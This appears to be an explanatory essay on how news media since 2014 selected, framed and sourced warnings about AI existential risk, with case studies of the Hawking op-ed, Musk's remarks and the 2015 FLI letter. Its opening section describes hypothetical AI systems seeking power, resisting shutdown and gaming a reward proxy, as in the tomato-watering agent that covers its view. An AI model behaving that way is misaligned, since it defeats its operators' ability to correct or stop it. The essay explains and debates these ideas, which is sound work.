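# News coverage of AI danger since 2014: how editors select the arguments and what the coverage does to opinion

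## Gatekeeping, framing and the argument for AI danger

Computer scientists and philosophers had argued for decades, mostly with each other, about whether artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. In 2014 and 2015 the argument reached the general press, which has published reporting and commentary on it since.

Before a warning about AI reaches newspaper readers, a reporter decides whom to call, an editor cuts the article to length, and someone else writes the headline and picks the photograph. Journalism scholars have studied such decisions since the 1940s. This section starts with the argument for AI danger itself, because readers need to know the argument to tell what a newspaper did to it.

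### The argument in full

A leading version comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) what he calls a "core argument" behind much of the concern. Rearranged a little and put in plain words, it runs like this:

1. It will become possible, and profitable, to build AI systems that make plans and that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
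2. A system of this kind pursues the goal that its training gave it, which may differ from the goal its makers had in mind.
3. Makers cannot write down everything people care about. They reward a stand-in instead, and a capable system can reach the stand-in by harmful means.
4. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and very hard to reach after somebody has pulled the plug. So most goals give a system a reason to gain power and to resist being stopped.
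5. The makers may put such a system to work anyway, because it looks useful and because its real goals are hard to detect.
6. If the systems are powerful enough, humanity could lose control of its future for good.

That last outcome is why people speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many versions of the argument also involve a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the argument doesn't need one. Carlsmith's premises, as listed in a table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), require superhuman skill only at some set of tasks that bring power.

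An AI might pursue a useful goal by harmful means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligence has to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run trials. Toy versions of this problem exist outside fiction. In one experiment, the designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

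The step about gaining power and resisting being stopped is called instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to the general press, wrote in 2012 that certain intermediate aims would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

None of the six steps requires the machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. "Goal" here means only the result towards which a system's behaviour steers. A chess program guards its king without being afraid. Instrumental convergence is slow to explain, which makes it an obvious thing for journalists to cut. Without it, readers need another reason for a machine to turn on its operators, and the familiar one from films is that the machine became conscious and angry.

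Sceptics dispute the same step. Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals but doubts that agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help him with plenty of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Catastrophe would require many kinds of agent to want enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments do not establish that they would. He also put the cancer machine example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, asking whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and the model refused on moral grounds.

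The bank robbery is a good point, but the chat with GPT-4o is a much weaker one. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what a system would do in the middle of a task, and Thorstad himself notes that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to say so. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its final goals. He argues that the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Other sceptics doubt that anyone will build systems of the required ability in the coming decades.

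AI systems also cause, or are about to cause, immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. For example, a hiring program might score women lower because its training records come from a firm that mostly hired men. A reporter can explain this without a theory of power, and can interview a woman the program turned down. People can worry about both these harms and extinction. The two concerns compete only if the distraction claim is true, meaning that attention to existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. That claim is more about the press and its readers than about AI, and it is testable in principle.

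### How a statement becomes a story

Gatekeeping means the decisions reporters and editors make about which claims to print and how to shorten or reshape them. The word comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. David Manning White applied it to news in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964). He had the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, whom he called Mr. Gates, save every agency dispatch he received during a week in February 1949 and write on each one he rejected why he had rejected it. Mr. Gates used about a tenth of the dispatches.

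White concluded that the choice of news is highly subjective, and he quotes notes such as "He's too Red", "Propaganda" and "Don't care for suicides". But his table also shows that 640 of some 1,330 notes were a version of "no space". A dispatch with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might have none at eleven. One editor in one week cannot represent all editors, but the finding about space suggests that a long argument can lose its middle steps even when no one at the paper dislikes them.

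A news value is a feature, such as conflict, a famous name or a threat, that makes editors more likely to run a story. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, proposed twelve such factors and tested some of their predictions on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They argued that events make news more easily if they are sudden, big, unambiguous, unexpected or bad, and if they involve elite people or a named person who can be held responsible. Strength on one factor, they added, can make up for weakness on another. They based these claims on the psychology of perception and admitted that they had no observations of journalists at work, so the list is better used as a source of hypotheses than as a finding.

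Galtung and Ruge's account of news selection predicts that editors will favor a celebrated scientist's warning of extinction, which is negative, surprising and attached to an elite person. They are less likely to choose the observation that AI designers reward stand-ins for what they want, which has no date, no culprit and no agreed meaning. Galtung and Ruge also expected each person in the chain to exaggerate whatever made an item newsworthy, and to prefer events that fit a sentence with a named actor as its subject. That preference is a poor fit for an argument whose main point is that harm can occur without anyone intending it.

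Timing also affects which stories editors run. Galtung and Ruge noted in 1965 that newspapers report a dam's inauguration but not its construction, because the inauguration happens between one day's paper and the next. Journalists call a current event that gives an editor a reason to run a story now, such as a film release or an open letter, a news peg. Most AI research is gradual work, like the construction of a dam, and doesn't provide one.

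After editors select a story, it still needs an angle. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, drew on scattered uses of the word "frame" in the social sciences to propose a single definition. A frame emphasises some features of an issue and omits others, and thereby typically defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgment and recommends a remedy. Frames can greatly change people's choices. Entman cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. In it, 72% of subjects chose a programme described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose the identical programme when the description said that 400 would die.

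News stories can frame the same new chatbot in two quite different ways. In one frame, the problem is loss of control, the cause is a race between companies, and the remedy is to slow down. In the other, the problem is unfair treatment, the cause is careless deployment, and the remedy is to enforce the law. A story can use either frame without making a false statement. Entman stresses that what a frame omits may influence readers as much as what it includes.

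Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) quotes the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and compared the issues they named with the content of nine news outlets serving the town. The correlation between the emphasis in the major news items and the voters' judgments was 0.967. That is very high, but it compares groups rather than individuals, over a handful of broad issues, and McCombs and Shaw say it does not prove the effect.

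The distinction between agenda-setting and framing has since blurred. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field came to study which attributes of an issue are prominent, as well as which issues are. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a newspaper could make AI a more important issue to its readers without making them any more afraid of extinction.

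### What selection does to the mix

If editors accept one kind of claim more readily than another, simple arithmetic gives the effect on the printed page. Let the odds of a warning be the number of extinction warnings divided by the number of all other statements about AI. Then:

published odds = odds in the pool × (acceptance rate of warnings ÷ acceptance rate of the rest)

In an invented example, 5 of every 100 statements about AI are extinction warnings, and editors print 60% of the warnings and 10% of the rest. On average, they print 3 warnings and 9.5 other statements, so warnings make up 24% of what readers see. Even if every printed statement accurately reports what somebody said, a reader who takes the coverage for a fair sample will think such warnings are almost five times as common as they are.

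The preferences of successive gatekeepers multiply, so they can greatly increase the share of warnings even if no gatekeeper has a strong preference. If a reporter, an editor and a website's front-page desk each favour warnings by two to one, the combined ratio is eight to one, and the share of warnings rises from 5% to about 30%.

In the week White studied, Mr. Gates printed 63 of the 205 column inches of science news he received, or 31%, nearly three times the 10.5% rate for everything else. He told White he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but he printed only 7% of that material, against 13% of the rest. He also printed crime news at a below-average rate, and disaster news at the average rate. So at least this one editor showed no special preference for alarming news.

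Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website mentioned them. Among the 15 causes studied, heart disease and cancer made up 56% of deaths and 7% of coverage. Homicide's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their political differences.

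Researchers still disagree about why bad news should have the advantage. Lamberson and Soroka (2024), in *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News*, argue that people and news media favour whatever is furthest from their expectations, and that bad news is usually further from them than good news. If they are right, warnings of extinction should attract less attention as readers get used to them. Soroka and Wlezien (2026), in *Negativity and Misinformation*, attribute a substantial part of the inaccuracy in news coverage generally to negativity. In a 2025 post on the blog of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, researchers who studied unemployment news argue that earlier tests for a bias towards bad news were misleading. They find that negative coverage tends to rise months before unemployment does, because journalists talk to firms and workers who already see trouble coming, so some of what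 looks like bias may be good reporting.

Measuring how editors select stories requires knowing what they had to choose from. *International News*, a critique in the *Journal of Peace Research*, faults most attempts to test Galtung and Ruge's theory for neglecting data from outside the media. Official statistics supply such data for unemployment, the test case in *The Gatekeeping Function*, but nobody keeps a register of everything researchers say about AI. A count of printed warnings alone therefore cannot show whether editors favoured them or researchers had begun to issue more.

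### Coverage before 2014

Before 2014, contests and products prompted most AI stories. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone the same year. A later content analysis of the *New York Times* found more optimism than pessimism about AI in its coverage. Warnings appeared occasionally. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a long essay in *Wired* in 2000 about the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and in 2009 the *New York Times* reported on a meeting where computer scientists discussed whether people might lose control of their machines. Reporters could have found the argument about goals and power, but Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence appeared in an academic journal, with no news event to prompt a story.

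## How the warnings of 2014 and 2015 became news

Warnings about AI lacked a news event until the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher, opened over the Easter weekend of 2014. Four scientists used the occasion to publish a warning in the Huffington Post, an American news and comment website. A bestselling book, a tweet, two much-quoted interviews and an open letter followed within nine months. In August 2014 a writer who took the danger seriously mocked reporters for trivialising it. By January 2015 AI researchers were complaining that reporters wrote about little besides the danger.

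### One article, two headlines

The four authors were Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist; and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They named autonomous weapons as a near-term problem and economic upheaval as a later one. Further ahead, they imagined machines repeatedly improving their own design, an idea they credited to the statistician Irving Good, and eventually out-inventing scientists and manipulating political leaders. They thought the world was treating AI much as if aliens had announced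 that they would arrive in a few decades and people had merely replied that they would leave the lights on.

Carlsmith's version of the argument has six steps. The article covers roughly the first, that machines may become extremely capable, and the last, that people may fail to control them. The authors had about 500 words and did not explain why a machine would end up with goals its makers never intended, or why it would try to gain power. They probably left those steps out themselves, rather than an editor cutting them, since the version a newspaper printed later lacks them too.

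The article seems to have drawn little notice at first, some of it from the authors' own institutions. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which three of the four authors advised, posted a brief notice titled *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. MIT News listed the article as a piece Tegmark had co-written about the need to spend more money studying the benefits and risks of AI. A blogger who reposted the text on 22 April remarked that Hawking did not often co-write opinion pieces, especially about a blockbuster.

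The British newspaper The Independent published the text again on Thursday 1 May, under a headline that began with Stephen Hawking's name. The headline continued, in quotation marks, "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence", and then asked whether we are taking AI seriously enough. The article contains no such sentence. The photo caption also credited the warning to Hawking alone, and only the smaller line below the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists". The opening was nearly word for word the same as before, except that it now described the film as "playing in cinemas".

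Other outlets picked up this version. Electronic Design, a trade magazine for engineers, ran *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, which cited The Independent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quoted the article at length on his blog, in the discussion under *Transcendence trailer* (2014). According to comments there, Hawking's name had also reached the business daily *Dagens Industri* and the satirical site *The Onion*. In October a Daily Dot writer recalled in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* that Hawking "made waves this spring" with "his essay".

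Hawking may not have been the essay's main author. Häggström noticed that The Independent presented Hawking as the front man, and said that if he had to bet, he would bet that Tegmark, who had published a very similar text before, had started the project and done the writing. The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*, an interview with Tegmark from the same year, introduces him as having "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". Neither source is a first-hand account of who wrote which sentence. Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI, appeared in none of these headlines.

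The comparison is too messy to show that putting Hawking's name first made the difference. The Independent was a different outlet in a different country, with a different readership. It published the article nearly two weeks later, on a working day rather than over a holiday weekend, when the film was already in cinemas and some people had already seen the article. Hawking was also an author of the Huffington Post version, so only the prominence of his name changed. Isolating the headline's effect would have required showing the same article to randomly chosen readers under each headline at the same time. The two placements still illustrate how much an editor can change the presentation of a warning without changing its argument.

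### A book, a tweet and a satire

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and covered what the article had left out. Raffi Khatchadourian, who profiled Bostrom for the *New Yorker* in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), called the book "a dense meditation" and was plainly surprised that it became a *New York Times* bestseller. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl chick to protect them and put off learning how to tame owls. Bostrom hedges throughout. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes, and he adds in a note that he does not know which ones.

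In August Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The tweet was short enough to quote in full, and it had a famous author, a threat and a comparison that every reader would understand, all of which make an item more likely to become news by Galtung and Ruge's account. Only the word "potentially" conveyed any of Bostrom's doubt about his own conclusions. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, later recommended the book too, and told an audience in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem.

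The same month, the blogger Scott Alexander published a satire, *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, which describes dangers his readers already believe in as if they were AI risk. In one joke, scientists tell the public not to worry about runaway global warming at 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide because levels are "not that high yet". This parodies reporters who answer warnings about future systems by pointing out how weak the present ones are. In another, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and, if the bombs hit factories, also put thousands of people out of work, which is roughly how some AI stories presented extinction and automation. In a third, tacticians suggest that Russia might invade Ukraine by parachuting in the 5th Battalion at night, experts reply that the 5th Battalion cannot do night drops, and the article concludes that Russia will not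 invade. This parodies articles that refute one illustrative scenario and treat the whole warning as refuted.

He also imagines an accurate article about climate change illustrated with a picture from a disaster film, and coverage that calls a plague that kills everyone "certainly fascinating" to people interested in microbiology. Most of these jokes are about coverage that plays down the danger or treats it as entertainment, and only a few are about exaggeration.

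Alexander did not count the coverage, and as a satirist he could choose the worst examples. He acknowledges this in his first lines, where he admits that the media had done "a much better job than I expected". The first reader to comment defended the press, writing that reporters had looked into the subject and found that most computer scientists who discussed the dangers of AI meant the kind that any technology has, while the few who talked about extinction mostly worked outside the academic mainstream. He added, "So that's what they write about. I don't really blame them." This is a fair description of the problem reporters faced in 2014, because the most prominent people making the argument were a philosopher and some physicists, and a journalist who called a computer science department would usually have heard a different view.

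Khatchadourian wrote that both sides appeared in caricature partly because the argument had played out on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals. The headlines, he wrote, offered either doom or a reprieve from it.

### Musk at MIT, Hawking at the BBC

The two remarks that did most to establish AI danger as a subject for headlines were both answers to questions at events where AI was not the main topic.

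On 24 October 2014 Musk spoke at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. Most of the audience's questions were about space travel, but one person asked about AI, "and that's when things got a bit spooky", according to a Mashable report quoted on the robotics site Robohub in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014). The Daily Dot told readers to skip more than an hour into the recording to watch the exchange. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he began his answer by saying people should be very careful about AI, and that "if I were to guess at what our biggest existential threat is", it was "probably that". He went on to compare AI research to "summoning the demon", as in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out".

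News reports made Musk's guess sound more certain than it was. Live Science's headline called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", leaving out his "if I were to guess" and "probably". In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, Kedmey (2014) wrote for *Time* that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms". Kedmey based his article on a *Washington Post* report, and *Fortune* reprinted it. The headline of International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked AI above two of that autumn's biggest news stories, but the article also reported that Musk had called on governments to start regulating the technology.

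The demon comparison conveys part of the argument, because the man with the holy water is too confident that he can control the demon. But a demon is malicious before anyone summons it, and readers already knew that motive from films.

Scripps News' *Elon Musk on AI* pointed out that Musk had been consistent on the subject and had talked to the business channel CNBC about it in June, so only the phrase was new in October.

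Hawking gave his warning on 2 December, in a BBC interview. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer system, and Intel had built a new version of it with help from the British company SwiftKey. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about this technology, which used a basic form of AI. He said that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had proved very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". It would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, he said, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

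The BBC reported Hawking's remark carefully, keeping his "could" in the headline and adding near the top that others were "less gloomy". The remark spread quickly. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) is time-stamped 9.56 am on 3 December in New Zealand, when it was still the evening of 2 December in London. A member of LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, noted in *[LINK] Steven Hawking warns of the dangers of AI* that the story was then the most read and most shared on the BBC's website. Nobody can check this now, but it is consistent with how quickly the story spread. The same poster observed that the story didn't discuss how to make such a system safe.

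Two days after the interview, Dowe (2014) used Hawking's remark as the news peg for *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, writing that Hawking had "revived the debate". *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, opened with HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* and then quoted seven academics, who disagreed with one another. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had spoken out. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said that Hawking had no evidence for it. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. Bostrom said that the threat was not immediate, but that machine intelligence would eventually surpass biological intelligence and that the transition would bring "significant existential risks".

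AFP's report was balanced and well sourced, but it gave Bostrom's conclusion without his reasons, so a reader could not have worked out from it why a very capable machine would be dangerous. It ended with Allan Tucker, a lecturer at Brunel University, who said that evolution had given people a drive to survive and that such a drive was very difficult to build into a machine. The instrumental convergence argument answers this objection directly, because it does not depend on a survival instinct, but the report left it out.

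### A closed conference and a mild letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded to reduce existential risks, held a conference for roughly 70 researchers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 4 January 2015. FLI wanted people to speak candidly, so it tried to keep the conference out of the news until it was over. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months, invited no journalists and afterwards declined to give out a complete list of attendees.

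There was some reason for caution, because the guests included people who built AI systems, legal scholars and people who feared that AI might end civilisation. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that these groups were not usually in the same room. Somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. An earlier meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California had ended in scepticism about the whole subject. The mood in Puerto Rico was different, and the conference produced a letter that nearly everyone could sign.

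FLI published the letter on Sunday 11 January under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Most of it describes progress in the field. It says that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, so it is important to study how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends "expanded research" to make sure that AI systems are robust and beneficial, and sums up the aim: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". A longer accompanying document sets out research topics from law and economics to computer security, and includes a section on superintelligence.

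The letter was general enough to suit a very mixed group. Bostrom signed, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". When the journal *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter later that year, it listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Russell was first, followed by the president of the main professional association for AI and a director of research at Microsoft, while Musk was 37th and Hawking 46th.

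The letter had over 70 signatures on the day of publication, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the number grew quickly, to nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* went to press.

Some outlets kept the letter's tone. AFP ran the headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) over a story that listed indiscriminate weapons, liability for self-driving cars and the loss of control over AI systems among the topics for research. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'" (copy posted by the blogger af334, 2015). The press office of the University of Washington (2015), where two faculty members had signed the letter, went no further than the words "robust" and "beneficial".

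Other headlines had little to do with the letter's text. On the technology news site CNET, Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which it said was decades away, and then quoted the letter accurately. The Irish site Silicon Republic put Musk and Hawking, the 37th and 46th signatories, in its headline. *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) presented the letter as a promise that AI would not end humanity, and ran with a picture of a Terminator.

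The strangest case is the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The title suggests restraining research, but the signatories had asked for more of it. The article was mostly accurate. It began with the signatories "pledging to ensure artificial intelligence research benefits mankind" and went on to cover disease, poverty, unemployment and the need for safeguards. Under the subheading "Rampant AI", however, the BBC reprinted Hawking's lines about the end of the human race from its own interview six weeks earlier. Those lines were not in the letter and were much more alarming than its calm recommendations. The video at the top of the page was also of Hawking.

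### The complaint in Popular Science

The article in Popular Science appeared within days, and its tone was furious. Its author called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and said that CNET and the BBC had published their stories without quoting anyone who had helped to write it. Both outlets instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher. He interviewed two people behind the letter for his own article.

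Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped write the letter, said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". He and his colleagues were trying to present this as one concern, but not a big one for them. According to the article, he saw the letter as a way to calm the public and draw attention to immediate harms, such as a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that the coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She said FLI had hoped to present AI researchers as responsible people trying to build something beneficial.

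The complaint about the headlines is right, especially about the BBC's. The BBC's "Rein in AI research" is false, while CNET's "Protect mankind from machines" is a lurid paraphrase of a wish that AI systems should do what people want. The complaint about the reporting is also fair up to a point, but FLI had kept reporters away from the conference, so anyone writing on the Monday had little more than a document to work from.

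The article is much weaker on journalists' motives. Its author wrote that journalists who covered AI "are lying to you," but he offered no evidence that anybody at the BBC or CNET knew a headline was wrong, and his article includes no comment from either outlet. Haste would explain the same stories, as would an editor writing the headline after reading the paragraph about Hawking.

He also drew too sharp a line between Selman's worries and the fear of superintelligence. Selman told him that AI systems often receive high-level goals, and that it was reasonable to study how to stop them from pursuing those goals in unanticipated ways. This is the third step of Carlsmith's argument in a milder setting. The mortgage program that breaks the law to assess a borrower and Russell's cancer machine go wrong in the same way, but differ in how much they can do. Selman did disagree about capability, since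 he doubted that systems would ever improve themselves explosively. But readers of Popular Science would have thought that the two camps had unrelated worries.

On 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a gift of $10 million, administered by FLI, for research along the lines of the letter. In a video he spoke of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". The Popular Science writer then updated his article, admitting that he had either "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence" or underestimated how panicked Musk was.

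That was a larger concession than he made it sound. His thesis was that the press had imposed a story about superintelligence on people who cared about other things. Yet FLI existed to reduce existential risks, as the BBC had correctly told its readers, and its main focus at the time was human-level AI. According to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), Musk, Hawking, Russell and Bostrom all sat on its advisory board. Reporters who turned to Musk and Hawking for context were quoting advisers whom FLI had chosen, and Musk was about to pay for the research. They misreported the letter but understood something true about its organisers. Selman may still have described his own reasons for signing accurately, but the thousands of signatories had no single purpose that a headline could report.

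FLI does not seem to have resented the coverage. Its announcement of the letter, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, ends by listing thirteen outlets, including the BBC and CNET, as "sample media coverage".

In July 2015, more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the next letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Conversation's *Open letter* named Musk and Hawking in its second sentence and noted that both had recently warned about the dangers of AI to mankind, although this letter was about a different subject. Musk's money had meanwhile made the subject of AI danger more respectable, and academics applied for the grants. When Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about the new interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, Bostrom was dismayed. He feared that these problems would crowd out the longer-term ones, the reverse of the distraction claim,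 which holds that long-term dangers draw attention away from present ones.

Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom came out in November 2015, nineteen months after the Huffington Post article. It explained instrumental convergence with the example of a machine built to win a game. The magazine piece was long enough to include this argument along with personal details about Bostrom, such as his vegetable smoothies, his nicotine gum and his plan to have his body frozen.

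## Whose warnings reporters quote

Stuart Russell was the first to sign the open letter of January 2015, but the headlines named Elon Musk. Ordinary newsroom routine would have led reporters to choose Musk anyway, though a writer in Popular Science blamed dishonest journalists.

### From an argument to a quotation

Suppose a reporter with no training in computer science has until four o'clock to write 600 words on whether people could lose control of AI. She can't tell whether an idea like instrumental convergence is sound, but she can check whether someone said it. "Physicist warns that AI could end the human race" is accurate if the physicist said so, whatever AI eventually does. Attribution lets her print a claim she can't assess, and it makes the speaker answerable for it instead of the newspaper.

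A reporter also needs a speaker her editor will accept. Neither can assess the argument, so the editor goes by title and reputation. Stephen Hawking needed no introduction. The head of an AI company needs five words, and a researcher who has spent ten years on the problem at a small institute needs a paragraph, which leaves less room for everything else in a 600-word article. The speaker's conclusion fits into a sentence, but the reasons for it would fill most of the article, so the reporter may include only the conclusion, as AFP did with Nick Bostrom in December 2014.

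British technology journalists described some of these pressures in interviews for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 study from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. One said that reporters who find a source with "a plausible manner" perhaps stick with them for too long. Looking for a new source takes time, and that person may say nothing usable. Some journalists admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets' articles, which a tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A researcher who talks to one newspaper can therefore be quoted in several.

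German research has found something similar. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, cites earlier work by the media researcher Daniel Nölleke on what makes an expert valuable to journalists. He lists mostly practical and superficial qualities, such as reliability, prominence and concise speech, and mentions actual expertise only briefly.

These conditions favor celebrities and company heads, whose press offices do part of the reporter's work. One of the British journalists estimated that at least one email mentioning AI arrived every day. Employees who resign from an AI company give reporters an event to cover on a particular day, and a person who gives up a good salary to speak seems to have less reason to mislead. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, he gave reporters a news event that a colleague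 who shared his fears but stayed would not have provided.

Former employees' claims are hard to check. Lüders and colleagues did not count people as experts if they only reveal inside information, because outsiders can't ask about something they don't know exists. A reporter with only one such source may have nobody to call for a second opinion.

Reporters are less likely to quote specialists who lack a well-known employer, or people whom AI systems have already harmed. A woman rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program read her application. A reporter could need weeks to find her, but can get a quotation from a chief executive's press office within hours.

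### The British baseline of 2018

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Academics made up about 17%, and there were a sixth as many government sources as industry sources. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

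These figures describe AI coverage in general, most of which was not about danger. A chief executive promoting a running shoe counts as an industry source, as does one warning of extinction, and an article that mentions Musk may be about his cars. Brennen and Nielsen themselves complained that the press amplified companies' claims about the value of AI. The study is still useful here because it shows whom reporters usually called, and they had the same contacts when a chief executive wanted to give a warning instead of launching a product.

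The 2019 study covered the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in Britain and another 150 in the United States. The researchers searched 114 news outlets for their names, going back to 1980. Ten people in each country received at least 70% of that country's mentions, and more than half of the 300 were never mentioned. Women made up 6% of the sample and received 6.7% of the mentions.

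The academics reporters mentioned most were mostly not the ones other academics cited most. The ten most cited Americans had 20.2% of the American citations but 3.6% of the news mentions, and the researchers found no significant relation between citations and mentions in their statistical model. Ties to industry mattered much more. The 16% of scholars who had them received 64.8% of all mentions. In the model, a British scholar with an industry affiliation received on average about 35 times as many mentions as one without, although the Reuters Institute warns that this estimate is very uncertain.

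Working for a technology company may not be why these researchers got press attention. Companies had been hiring prominent researchers for years, so some of them were probably famous first. Either way, professors quoted about AI in 2019 often had a stake in a company.

### Sources after ChatGPT

Lüders and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and April 2024. They found 1,247 instances of a person commenting on the technology. People from business accounted for 30.1% of these, scientists for 29.8%, and politicians and officials for 12%. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accounted for about 2.6% each, and most people appeared only once.

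The industry share was close to the 2018 British figure, but industry no longer had a two-to-one lead over academics. Lüders and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the fear that industry leads the debate.

The researchers also sorted the speakers by expertise, and those results are a little less reassuring. Among speakers who offered any expertise, about 41% had practical skill in developing AI systems. Roughly a quarter offered moral judgments about AI and its consequences, and only a fifth could speak as researchers about how the technology works. Many of the scientists thus appeared as commentators on ethics. A reader who wanted to know why a system might end up with a goal its makers never intended would have needed to hear from someone in the smallest group. The researchers found the classification difficult and say its reliability allows only tentative conclusions.

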